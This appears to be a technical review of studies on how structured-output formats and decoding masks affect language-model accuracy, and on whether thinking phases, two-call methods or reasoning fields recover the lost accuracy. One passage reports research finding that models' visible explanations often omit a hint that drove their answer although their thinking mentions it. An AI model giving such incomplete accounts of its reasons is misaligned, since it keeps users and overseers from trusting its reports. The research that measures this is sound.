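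### Why a mask cannot lower a strict score

A harmful mask seems to contradict the October 2026 theorem by Nguyen and colleagues. Masking divides the probability of a correct answer by the feasible masses along its path. None of these masses is above 1, so masking can't make that answer less likely.

But the theorem uses strict scoring, in which a right answer counts only if it is in the expected format. To see why this matters, suppose that after the same thinking, a model is right 98% of the time when it answers in prose and 88% of the time when it answers in JSON, and that it always completes valid JSON once it has written an opening brace.

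| | Brace has probability 0.02 | Brace has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion at the first token (nats) | 3.91 | 0.05 |
| No mask, right answers in any format (%) | 97.8 | 88.5 |
| No mask, right answers in valid JSON (%) | 1.8 | 83.6 |
| Mask (%) | 88.0 | 88.0 |

In the first column, the mask raises the strict score from 1.8% to 88% and lowers the lenient score from 97.8% to 88% on the same outputs. The masked accuracy is identical in the two columns, although the distortion is almost eighty times as large in the first. Distortion measures how far the mask moves the model from what it would have written, while masked accuracy depends on how well the model does once it is writing JSON.

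Reddy and colleagues derive the same formula for the probability of a valid output, so the two papers agree on the mathematics. Their own MATH-500 results show both sides of it. The models had no thinking phase, and the prompt described the JSON schema in every column:

| Model | No mask, right answers in any format (%) | No mask, right answers in valid JSON (%) | Mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
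| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Reddy and colleagues compare the first column with the last and find that masking lowers scores by 9 to 28 points, while the format request lowers them by at most about 5. They therefore attribute the loss to the decoder, whereas Lee and colleagues found that most of it comes from the request. With strict scoring, the middle column is the right comparison, and the loss from masking disappears. Without a mask, Qwen2.5-7B gave many right answers in outputs that weren't valid JSON. The mask made nearly all of its outputs valid, but few of those answers were still right.

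That is a real loss for a developer whose program can extract an answer from loosely formatted text, but not for one whose program accepts only valid JSON, because it could never have used those answers. One result still doesn't fit the theorem well. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B scored 91.1% with the prompt alone and 86.4% with a mask, both under strict scoring. If the scores are accurate, something besides the mask probably differed between the runs.

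The theorem also doesn't apply when the mask and the prompt conflict. In a small test, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. A schema with a fixed list of labels could cause the same problem if the prompt uses different words.

Changing the answer field's data type may also lower accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues required an integer instead of a string, Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped from 49.4% to 45.9% on GSM8K. They report a larger drop for Qwen2.5-3B, from 81.6% to 63.0%. However, their main results list 73.2% for that model with a string and 81.6% for the 7B model, so the 3B model's drop may be nearer 10 points.

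### Testing the theorem

Nguyen and colleagues tested their argument on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all with thinking off. Ten solved problems, and the eleventh rewrote answers for the two-call method. In one arrangement, called In-Writing, the mask applied only to a short JSON answer at the end. This resembles a thinking phase, except that the reasoning is part of the visible answer.

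On Last Letter, a mask that enforced only the JSON format did not reduce any model's accuracy. It raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy from 50.1% to 63.0%, but the other nine models gained at most 1.2 points. Adding the rule that the answer must have exactly four letters raised accuracy by a further 1 to 17 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the length rule, which developers can add only when they know the answer's length in advance.

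When the whole response had to be JSON, some gains were very large. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K without a mask and 86.7% with one. This gain overstates any improvement in reasoning, because only 0.2% of the unmasked outputs counted as valid. One common reason for rejection was that the model had put its JSON inside a Markdown code fence. Many applications strip such fences, and for them the gain would be far smaller. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting fenced answers may seem harsh, but point out that their mask blocks the fence. If a fenced answer counted as correct, the mask would be excluding correct answers, and the theorem would no longer apply.

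The theorem does not guarantee the same protection when a mask is applied to the reasoning. When the software forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", Qwen3.5-27B rose from 81.9% to 84.3% on the AIME 2026 problems, while Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

### The collapse of GPT-5.4 nano

The most extreme failure of a mask was with GPT-5.4 nano, whose MATH-500 score fell 59 points under enforced XML. Lee and colleagues found that requesting XML without enforcing it lowered the model's score by only 2.7 points. For LaTeX, enforcement raised the loss from 2.3 points to 28.7.

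The theorem doesn't rule this out, because Lee and colleagues scored leniently, but it does narrow the explanations. The model was right 86.2% of the time without the mask and 29.5% of the time with it. If the mask was the only thing that changed, the unmasked model can't have given a right answer in valid XML much more than 29.5% of the time, so about two thirds of its right answers must have broken the grammar in some way. The other possibility is that OpenAI's service changes more than the mask when it enforces XML.

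Thinking was off in these runs, and the model wrote placeholders where it should have put results it hadn't worked out. After a thinking phase, the model would have a finished result to copy, which should make placeholders less likely, but these runs didn't test that.

### Whether the answer matches the thinking

A model can also contradict its own reasoning. In one Last Letter response that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, the model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, then answered "aaday". The four-letter mask changed this to "aady". A mask can correct such an error only if the answer breaks the format, so a wrong four-letter answer like "aadd" would have passed.

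Several studies have compared answers with the thinking before them, though none gives a simple error rate for structured output. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) altered the conclusion of a finished trace and checked whether the final answer followed the new conclusion. Six open reasoning models often failed to follow it. This result overstates the problem for normal use, because the altered conclusion contradicts the reasoning above it, and a model that returns to the original answer may be following that reasoning.

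In the same study, Xiong and colleagues found that models often continue reasoning in the visible answer. To test whether this matters, they compared ordinary answers with ones the model had to give immediately, without explanation. An answer-only schema imposes the same restriction, so the model can still use its thinking but has no room to continue or correct it.

The final answer sometimes corrects an error in the thinking, so a mismatch between the two can be an improvement. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that gave the right final answer after researchers had corrupted their thinking. This still happened when the researchers removed the question, so the models weren't just ignoring the corrupted thinking and starting again.

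The model can also simply fail to deliver the result of its thinking. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports on 697 incorrect traces from a task with an integer answer. In 434 of them, the visible reasoning didn't lead to the number the model returned. In some others, the model computed an integer that never appeared in the visible answer because it stayed in the thinking or was lost in the formatting. These figures don't show how often a correct result goes missing, because they cover only failures and some providers supplied a summary instead of the real thinking.

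Measuring that rate would require care. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) used a program to extract the answer from the thinking. When the same program was run on final answers, it agreed with the official scoring on only 90.7% of them. With a program like that, faulty extraction alone could account for a mismatch of a few percent.

The explanation in a visible answer may be a less reliable guide to the model's thinking than the conclusion is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer of an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the thinking mentioned the hint but the visible answer didn't. Only 0.5% had the hint in the visible answer but not in the thinking. An "explanation" field filled in after thinking could likewise omit the main reason for the answer, even if the answer matches the thinking.

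### Format instructions after thinking

A long thinking phase puts a lot of text between the format instructions and the answer, and models may then follow the instructions less well. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning could lower their accuracy at following instructions. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the instructions, and one of their remedies is to reason only when the task needs it.

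Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested the effect of the thinking phase by switching it on and off in the same models. The models answered the 541 prompts of IFEval, which contain instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a minimum number of highlighted sections. No mask enforced these instructions. With thinking on, the share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points in five Qwen3 models. It rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points in three of four Hunyuan models, made by Tencent, and stayed the same in the fourth.

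These small totals combine larger gains and losses. In the Qwen3 models, between 10% and 20% of the prompts switched between pass and fail. Thinking raised pass rates by 5.3 points for instructions that apply to the whole response, such as reaching a word count, and lowered them by 8.5 points for exact details, such as using only lower-case letters or ending with a set phrase.

Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so some of that contrast was inevitable. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test, and all four showed the same pattern, losing 5 to 10 points on exact details. Longer answers explain much of the loss, since they have more places for an error such as a stray comma. Among pairs of Qwen3 answers of similar length, the loss was only about 2 points.

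A model could be aware of the rule and still break it. For instructions about the whole response, the thinking was most relevant to the rule in the 39 cases where the model passed with thinking off and failed with it on.

The instruction to answer in JSON fell into neither group, because thinking had no consistent effect on it across the Qwen3 models. A developer who combines thinking with enforcement doesn't rely on the model to follow that instruction. The exact details are a greater concern, because they often apply to text inside a string field. If the prompt asks for an amount without a comma but the schema accepts any string, "1,450" is valid JSON and the mask will allow it.

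## How much accuracy thinking recovers

Turning thinking on removes most of the format tax in mathematics, science and logic, at least in the models tested so far. The main evidence comes from six open-weight models that Lee and colleagues ran both with and without thinking. They used the same questions, formats and prompts in both settings, and compared each structured score with a freeform score from the same setting.

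The table shows the average tax over four formats and three prompts, each with and without enforcement. Each cell lists the tax in percentage points, first with thinking off and then with thinking on. A negative figure means structured output was more accurate than freeform.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 7 → −1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → −1 | 5 → −2 | 11 → −1 |
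| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5 → 2 | 2 → −2 | −3 → 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7 → 0 | 5 → −2 | 4 → 1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 10 → 3 | −3 → −3 | 6 → 1 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 6 → 0 | 8 → −4 | −1 → −8 |

On MATH-500, the average accuracy loss from structured output over the six models fell from about 7 points to less than 1. On GPQA-Diamond, five of the six models did slightly better in structured output than in freeform once thinking was on. That advantage is weak evidence of a real benefit, because every comparison for a given model and task uses the same freeform run. If a model scored low by chance in that one run of 198 questions, every structured format looks better by comparison.

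The wording of the format request can still affect accuracy after thinking. OLMo 3.1 32B lost between 7.1 and 10.5 points on MATH-500 when the prompt contained a formal description of the LaTeX structure, but less than 1 point when it contained only examples. With thinking off, the same description had lowered its score by about 6 points, so thinking made this loss larger. Nemotron3-Nano did better with a description on ZebraLogic. With thinking on, it beat its freeform score by an average of 11 points when the prompt described the format, but by only 2 when the prompt gave only examples. Lee and colleagues do not explain either result.

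### Two gains in one number

A developer who turns thinking on usually sees one change, in the accuracy of the structured output. That change has two parts. Write F for freeform accuracy and S for structured accuracy, each with thinking on or off:

S_on − S_off = (F_on − F_off) + (tax_off − tax_on)

Part of the accuracy gain is the general benefit of thinking, which the model would also get when answering in prose. The rest is accuracy that the model would otherwise lose by producing structured output.

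Here are five cases from Lee and colleagues' full results. In each, the model answered in JSON, the prompt contained the schema and examples, and nothing enforced the format. The first two columns of figures are percentages and the rest are percentage points.

| Model and task | JSON, thinking off | JSON, thinking on | Change | Change in freeform | Tax recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 79.1 | 93.4 | +14.3 | +9.3 | +5.0 |
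| OLMo 3 7B, MATH-500 | 79.5 | 90.8 | +11.3 | −0.8 | +12.1 |
| Nemotron3-Nano, GPQA-Diamond | 36.9 | 60.6 | +23.7 | +0.1 | +23.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B, ZebraLogic | 65.0 | 54.0 | −11.0 | −17.6 | +6.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, ZebraLogic | 78.8 | 68.2 | −10.6 | −3.6 | −7.0 |

With thinking, Qwen3-32B's JSON accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 14.3 points, but its freeform accuracy also rose by 9.3. Thinking therefore recovered 5.0 of the 5.3 points originally lost to JSON output. The JSON gain alone overstates this protection almost threefold.

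Even the 5.0 is open to doubt, because models tend to lose little accuracy to a format on questions they find easy, and thinking makes many questions easier. The loss might therefore shrink because the model got better at mathematics, not because it finished reasoning before it wrote any JSON.

The second and third rows count against that explanation. With thinking, OLMo 3 7B's freeform accuracy on MATH-500 slipped from 90.5% to 89.7%, yet the 11-point loss from structured output disappeared. Nemotron3-Nano's freeform accuracy on GPQA-Diamond stayed at 54%, while its structured accuracy went from 17 points below freeform to 6.6 points above it. Thinking hadn't made these models better at the questions in general, so some of the recovery seems to come from reasoning outside the format.

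Lee and colleagues also tested whether thinking changed accuracy by more than chance in 72 combinations of model, task and format. It significantly improved 43 and significantly worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. That average matches their full results for structured output with thinking against structured output without it, under the unenforced prompt used in the table above. It therefore contains both kinds of gain, and the freeform scores make it possible to separate them approximately:

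| Task | Improved | Worsened | No significant change | Average gain | Also in freeform | Tax recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 22 | 0 | 2 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8 | 3 | 13 | 4.2 | −2.1 | 6.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 13 | 8 | 3 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| All | 43 | 11 | 18 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

On each of the three tasks, thinking recovers 5 to 6 points of the accuracy lost to structured output. Its general benefit varies much more, from a gain of nearly 10 points in mathematics to a small loss in science. This variation is why thinking looks dependable on MATH-500 but risky on ZebraLogic.

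### When a vanished tax hides a loss

The tax can be misleading by itself, as OLMo 3 7B's results on ZebraLogic show. With thinking off, the model solved 69.3% of the puzzles in freeform output and 65.0% in JSON, a tax of 4.3 points. With thinking on, it solved 51.7% in freeform output and 54.0% in JSON, so the tax became a 2.3-point advantage for JSON even though JSON accuracy fell by 11 points.

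The accuracy gap between freeform and JSON output disappeared because freeform accuracy fell further. Any report of a gap near zero should therefore include both accuracy figures.

The same problem accounts for all eight significant losses on ZebraLogic. These were the only drops among the 24 combinations, and they came from the two OLMo models, which lost 7 to 19 points across the four formats. The three largest drops on GPQA-Diamond also came from OLMo models, so the three significant losses there are probably theirs too. In the data from Lee and colleagues, who describe thinking as a remedy that makes matters worse in 15% of cases, that risk seems limited to one family of models and appears in freeform output as well.

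### Whether the token limit explains the OLMo losses

The most likely cause is that the OLMo models ran out of tokens. Lee and colleagues' limit of 8,192 tokens had to cover both the thinking and the visible answer. This is an inference, because they don't report how many responses reached the limit on each task, but two results support it.

In *ZebraLogic* (2025), the paper that introduced the logic puzzles, OpenAI's o1-mini used an average of 5,145 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle and o1-preview used 5,346. With averages that high, many individual puzzles could need more than 8,192 tokens.

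A second call, with its own 8,192 tokens, raised OLMo 3 7B's ZebraLogic accuracy about 14 points above its freeform score with thinking. This may be because many of the first responses ended without an answer.

Another possible cause is a difference in training. Qwen3 models can turn thinking on and off in the same weights, but OLMo 3 models don't work that way. *Aletheia* (2026) notes that the 7B model comes in separate "Think" and "Instruct" versions. If Lee and colleagues used one version for each setting, their OLMo results compare two differently trained models, and the training could account for some of the loss, as well as some of OLMo 3 7B's recovery on MATH-500.

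A token limit can also make the tax look smaller than it is. If the model runs out of tokens on a question in both formats, it gets the question wrong in both, so the question can't count as a flip. Suppose this happens on 30% of questions, and the format lowers accuracy by 6 points on the rest. The measured tax would then be 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points. This effect can't explain much of the recovery for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, because the model answered 93.7% of questions correctly in freeform and so can't have run out of tokens on many. The effect could be considerable for OLMo 3 7B on ZebraLogic.

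In one run from *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of how models make environmental decisions, short token limits left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models without a readable choice. Letting each model finish its reasoning and then extracting the choice with a schema raised the share of usable answers to between 96% and 100% for every affected model.

Verma recommends raising the token limit until almost no responses are cut short and accuracy stops rising. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on grade-school problems was 51.6% at a limit of 256 tokens, 92.0% at 512 and 93.2% at 1,024. The limit for a thinking model needs to be tested separately.

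### Why thinking does not rescue writing

Thinking did much less for prose. On WritingBench, Lee and colleagues had models write in LaTeX with thinking on and off, and used another model to judge the quality. The prompt contained the format description and examples, and nothing enforced the format. Quality is on a scale of 0 to 100, and the loss is freeform quality minus LaTeX quality:

| Model | Freeform quality, off → on | LaTeX quality, off → on | Loss, off → on |
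|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 → 56.6 | 49.9 → 48.2 | 6.8 → 8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 → 54.2 | 37.8 → 42.3 | 13.7 → 11.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.4 → 35.6 | 25.6 → 29.1 | 6.8 → 6.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.7 → 71.1 | 56.9 → 63.2 | 4.8 → 7.9 |

The loss grew in Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 nano and shrank a little in the other two. In a fifth model, which had the largest loss, it grew from 15.7 to 18.6 points. Removing the LaTeX markup before judging made little difference. GPT-5 nano's loss still grew, from 4.0 to 6.4 points, so the markup's effect on the judge doesn't explain the increase.

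GPT-5 nano showed the reverse of OLMo 3 7B's pattern on the logic puzzles. With thinking, its LaTeX writing improved by 6.3 points, but its freeform writing improved by 9.4, so the loss widened. Only Qwen3-32B wrote worse LaTeX with thinking on, and by less than 2 points. Lee and colleagues found that most of the LaTeX losses were statistically significant, but they don't report a test of whether thinking changed the size of those losses, and a change of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance.

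Lee and colleagues don't say why thinking fails here, but the two kinds of task leave different amounts of work for the visible answer. In a mathematics problem, the model can work out the whole result while thinking, such as a train's average speed of 80 km/h, and then only has to copy it into a field. For an essay, the model may settle the argument, the order of the paragraphs and a few good phrases while thinking, but it still has to choose hundreds of words while producing LaTeX.

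In terms of the earlier formula, a mathematics trace r almost fixes the visible answer x, so the format request f has little influence. An essay plan still allows many different texts, so f can affect which one the model writes. On this account, thinking should protect writing only if the model drafts the full text before the end marker. The two-call method roughly does this, because its second call starts from a complete piece of prose. In most of these models, that method lost less quality than thinking did.

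Drafting the full text during thinking would use up much of the token limit, because the model would have to write everything twice. It is not known whether models ever do this on WritingBench, but one could check by measuring how many of the final sentences already appear in the thinking.

### Claude Opus 4.7 on competition problems

Lee and colleagues' results for thinking on reasoning tasks cover only open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. For a large commercial model, the closest evidence is a small test by Fan, who ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems. The model's score under the full JSON schema rose from 91.0% to 94.7% with extended thinking, and Fan reports that the gap between its JSON and prose scores shrank from 5.3 percentage points to 2.3.

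With so few problems, it is easier to count them:

| Condition | Solved, out of 133 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, thinking off | 128 | 96.2 |
| JSON, thinking off | 121 | 91.0 |
| JSON, thinking on | 126 | 94.7 |

The second gap must use a baseline of 129 correct, or 97.0%, rather than the 128 in the first row. A gap of 2.3 points is three problems, but 128 and 126 differ by only two, or 1.5 points. The baseline may come from a prose run with thinking on, which would be the right comparison, but Fan doesn't identify it. If it does come from such a run, thinking helped the model solve one more problem in prose and five more in JSON, so it recovered four of the seven problems originally lost to JSON.

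Fan gives a p-value of 0.27, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. That figure can't be for the three-problem gap, because Fan uses the exact form of McNemar's test, in which a difference of three problems gives a p-value of 0.25, 0.375 or something higher. It would fit the five-problem rise in the JSON score if thinking fixed nine problems and the model newly missed four others. The test therefore probably compares the JSON answers with and without thinking, and doesn't establish whether the remaining gap to prose is real.

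The result is in the same direction as those from the open models, but it comes from a single run, and the model had little room to improve. Fan treats it as exploratory.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a comparison of freeform and structured output, each with and without thinking, for a model released in the second half of 2026. Such a comparison is difficult partly because some of the newest models don't let developers turn thinking off.

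*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on decision tasks such as choosing an apartment or arranging meetings. The model completed 1,080 tasks under each of two sets of output requirements, one of which explicitly demanded JSON. The JSON requirement raised its accuracy by 2.87 points, or 31 decisions. It got 33 more matching tasks right, one fewer in both meetings and allocation, and the same number in apartments. The study had no run without thinking, so it can't show whether thinking is why the JSON requirement didn't lower accuracy. The explicit requirement may also have made it clearer what the answer should contain.

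Thinking doesn't always help newer models either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests character-level tasks, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with thinking off and 81.9% with it on. For Gemma 4 31B, thinking made no real difference. The researchers suggest that long reasoning adds variation to tasks that a model can already do almost perfectly. Because of this effect, turning thinking on to protect a JSON answer could reduce accuracy more than the format would.

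### Extraction

Many developers use structured output to extract facts from documents, not to solve problems. The answer is already in the document, so the format has less reasoning to disrupt, and Lee and colleagues expect a smaller loss of accuracy on such tasks.

Thinking can still help a model find more of the facts. In *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026), Qwen 3.5 Plus had to list the attributes of industrial products from pictures. With a single image, thinking raised the share of true attributes it found from 70.5% to 79.7%, and the share of its answers that were correct from 79.1% to 82.9%. When the information was spread over several images, turning thinking off raised the share of attributes found by 1.1 points. The researchers conclude that the hard part there is locating the right image, which reasoning doesn't solve.

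*AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports a similar split for documents. Thinking helped models answer chart questions that required calculation, but it helped less on plain extraction and sometimes hurt, because the models' reasoning introduced details that weren't in the document.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested extraction by giving 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema. It turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, on the grounds that extraction is closer to looking something up than to solving a problem. On text, most models followed the schema at least 95% of the time, but the best model got only 83.0% of the individual values right. Thinking might have prevented some of those errors, but the benchmark has no runs that would show whether it does.

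None of these extraction studies includes a freeform baseline. They measure whether thinking improves structured answers, but they can't separate the general benefit of thinking from the recovery of accuracy lost to the structured format.

### Tool calls

Results for tool calls are mixed too. *CCTU* (2026) tests models on using tools under complicated constraints. Most did better with thinking on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one task, after its first query failed, Claude adjusted its parameters and found the information with thinking off, but with thinking on it changed several parameters at once, tried combinations that didn't work and never found the answer. Some models also became more confident in a wrong first solution as they reasoned, and then ignored the tools' error messages.

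More reasoning can make a function call fail. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), models chose among two to four functions and filled in the arguments as JSON. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with the amount of reasoning. After long reasoning, models sometimes broke the JSON format or called a function that didn't exist. Constrained decoding could prevent the format errors, and it could also prevent calls to nonexistent functions if the schema lists the permitted names. The model could still pick the wrong function from that list.

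Scoring can also make a thinking model look worse at tool calls than it is. Verma tested one reasoning model that wrote its calls in its own format, which the standard parser couldn't read. The parser marked only 20.5% of the calls as valid and 10.5% as correct. It also gave the model 97.5% for correctly not calling a tool, because it counted unreadable calls as no call. Verma left that model out of the comparison.

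## Other ways to reason before formatting, and what they cost

Without a thinking phase, developers can still separate reasoning from formatting by making a second call, rearranging the output or delaying the mask. These methods work on models that can't think before answering, and some add only a few tokens.

### The two-call method

In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the first call contains only the question, and the model answers in prose. The second call adds that answer and the format request, and the model rewrites the answer in the required format. With a for the prose answer, the two calls are:

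first call: draw a from p(a | q)

second call: draw x from p(x | a, q, f)

The format request f doesn't appear in the first line, so it can't affect the reasoning, as it might in a thinking phase.

Across 72 combinations of model, task and format with thinking off, the second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 and worsened it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. Thinking produced a larger average gain but worsened accuracy in more combinations.

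The table gives JSON accuracy on MATH-500, in percent. The format request contained the schema and examples, and nothing enforced the format.

| Model | One call, thinking off | Two calls, thinking off | One call, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.1 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5 | 83.8 | 93.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 84.8 | 95.2 | 91.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 79.5 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 50.8 | 67.6 | 86.4 |
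| Nemotron3-Nano | 73.2 | 74.5 | 92.8 |

With two calls, every model returned to about its freeform accuracy or a few points above it. The second call only rewrites a finished answer, so it can't normally improve on freeform accuracy by much. Thinking also makes most of these models better at mathematics, and four of them scored 7 to 19 points higher with thinking than with two calls. The exceptions were the OLMo models, because thinking barely changed their freeform accuracy on these problems.

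### Thinking in the first call

Combining the two methods should give the benefits of both, and on GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic it seemed to do even more. All six models averaged 7 to 15 points above their freeform accuracy with thinking. The second call's fresh token limit probably helped when the first call had run out of tokens, because the model could still pick an option, and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

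On mathematics problems, which have no options to guess from, the results ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 9, the latter in OLMo 3.1 32B. When the second prompt contained a formal description of XML, Markdown or LaTeX, that model's accuracy usually fell 13 to 22 points below its freeform accuracy. With examples alone, it stayed within 3 points. With both a description and examples, its accuracy in JSON stayed within 1 point.

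Lee and colleagues don't explain this. They described JSON with JSON Schema and the other three formats in Lark, a notation for writing grammars. Lark alone can't be the cause, because the same descriptions did no harm when the first call ran without thinking. The problem must therefore involve the answer that the first call passed on, or the model that received it. The second call never sees the thinking, and a model that has worked out the problem there may give only a brief visible answer. Another possibility is that the second call used the "Think" version of OLMo with its thinking switched off, a condition that its training may not have covered.

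Other models failed on different prompts. Nemotron3-Nano lost 4 to 8 points on MATH-500 when the second prompt had only examples, and much less or nothing when it had a description. Qwen3-8B had trouble with a LaTeX description without examples, even with thinking off in both calls. It scored 27% on ZebraLogic with two calls, compared with 63% in freeform output. Adding two examples raised the two-call score to 66%. The description alone did no harm in a single call with thinking on, where the model scored 74%. A developer who uses two calls therefore has to test the second prompt as carefully as the first.

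### Writing, and the cost of a second call

The two-call method protected writing quality better than thinking did, though the conversion to LaTeX still lowers it somewhat. On WritingBench with thinking off, the method reduced the quality lost to LaTeX from 6.8 points to 0.5 for Qwen3-32B, from 13.7 to 6.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 4.8 to 1.5 for GPT-5 nano. SmolLM3-3B improved less, from 6.8 to 4.2.

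With thinking on in the first call, GPT-5 nano's LaTeX essays scored 70.0, the highest of its four results and almost as high as its freeform writing. SmolLM3-3B lost 12.9 points, about twice as many as in a single call.

Lee and colleagues say the method requires an extra call, a longer wait and roughly twice the tokens. The overhead depends on how much the model has to write in the second call. In tests that Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026, the schema had only an answer field, so the model wrote very little in that call. They still describe token use as nearly double, because the model had to read the whole first answer. An essay takes more tokens, because the model has to write all of it again.

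Reddy and colleagues' second call added little running time over a whole batch of problems, but a person who needs one answer still has to wait for two calls in a row.

The second call can also change the answer, as Reddy and colleagues found with correct drafts. Nguyen and colleagues saw both good and bad changes in the logs from *Let Me Speak Freely?*. On Last Letter, the second model sometimes removed hyphens or spaces, which turned a wrong answer into a right one. On the medical task, it sometimes put a conversational phrase before the diagnosis, and the scoring program then couldn't read it. A mask on the second call would prevent these added phrases.

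### A reasoning field before the answer

The developer puts a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. This needs no second call and no special software.

The model still reasons inside the format, though, and the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested lost accuracy even with the fields in this order.

In October, Nguyen and colleagues compared a reasoning field with two calls and with In-Writing, the method that starts the mask after free reasoning. Thinking was off, and the masks enforced both the JSON and simple rules about the answer, such as its length. Accuracy is in percent:

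| Model | GSM8K, field | GSM8K, two calls | GSM8K, In-Writing | Last Letter, field | Last Letter, two calls | Last Letter, In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.8 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 2.0 | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 9.8 | 68.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 92.6 | 93.9 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
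| SmolLM3-3B | 77.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 0.2 | 62.4 | 63.4 |

The larger models lost little accuracy on GSM8K when they reasoned inside JSON, but three models almost completely failed on Last Letter. On a harder version of Last Letter with eight names, over 96% of those three models' enforced outputs were valid JSON but under 2% were correct, so broken syntax doesn't explain those failures.

However, Kurt got 77% on Last Letter from Llama-3-8B in enforced JSON, using a prompt with a worked example. The October tests, where the model scored 2%, used prompts without examples, so the prompt probably caused part of the failure.

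A model may also fill a field named "reason" with a summary instead of its working. In one unenforced response, the model went through all eight names in prose and then wrote a JSON object whose "reason" field described the method in one sentence. A mask would have blocked the prose, leaving only the field for reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 73 tokens per Last Letter response in enforced JSON and 157 with In-Writing. Shorter working isn't always worse, though, as Qwen3-8B also wrote less in JSON and was more accurate there.

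### Prose first, then JSON

Fan tested a prompt that asks for free reasoning and JSON in the same reply. The model first solves the problem in natural language, ignoring formatting, then writes a marker line and puts its solution into JSON. As with extended thinking, the prompt includes the format from the start, but the model doesn't have to use it while reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of hard mathematics problems solved:

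| Model | Prose | Prose, then JSON | Full JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 56.7 | 37.4 |

Delaying the JSON recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o did better with the delayed JSON than in prose, but the difference could be chance, and Fan suggests the more detailed prompt may have helped.

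These percentages overstate the benefit of the delay, because the delayed prompt also used a much smaller schema, which asked only for a restatement of the problem, a list of steps and the answer. In Fan's separate test of schema sizes, Haiku scored 86% with a similarly small schema and no delay, compared with 82% with the delayed prompt. For Haiku, the smaller schema could account for the whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 47% with the small schema and 57% with the delayed prompt, so the delay itself may have helped there, though the figures come from different runs.

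Delaying the JSON also makes the model write its solution twice, which uses more tokens. Enforcing a schema over the whole reply would block the prose, so the JSON isn't guaranteed to match the schema unless the software can wait until the prose ends to enforce it. The program also has to find the JSON after the marker line.

### Ranking interfaces by room for reasoning

Fan ranks the interfaces by how much a model can reason before it has to follow the format. The figures are percentages of the same 100 problems, and a dash marks a combination that the ranking doesn't include:

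| Interface | Room for free reasoning | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Full | 87 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude's text followed by a tool call | Full | 88 | – | – |
| Reasoning in one round, tool call in the next | Yes | 86 | 51 | 59 |
| Optional tool call | Yes | – | 57 | – |
| Prose, then JSON | Yes, through the prompt | 84 | 59 | 55 |
| JSON mode without a schema | Partial | – | 51 | 51 |
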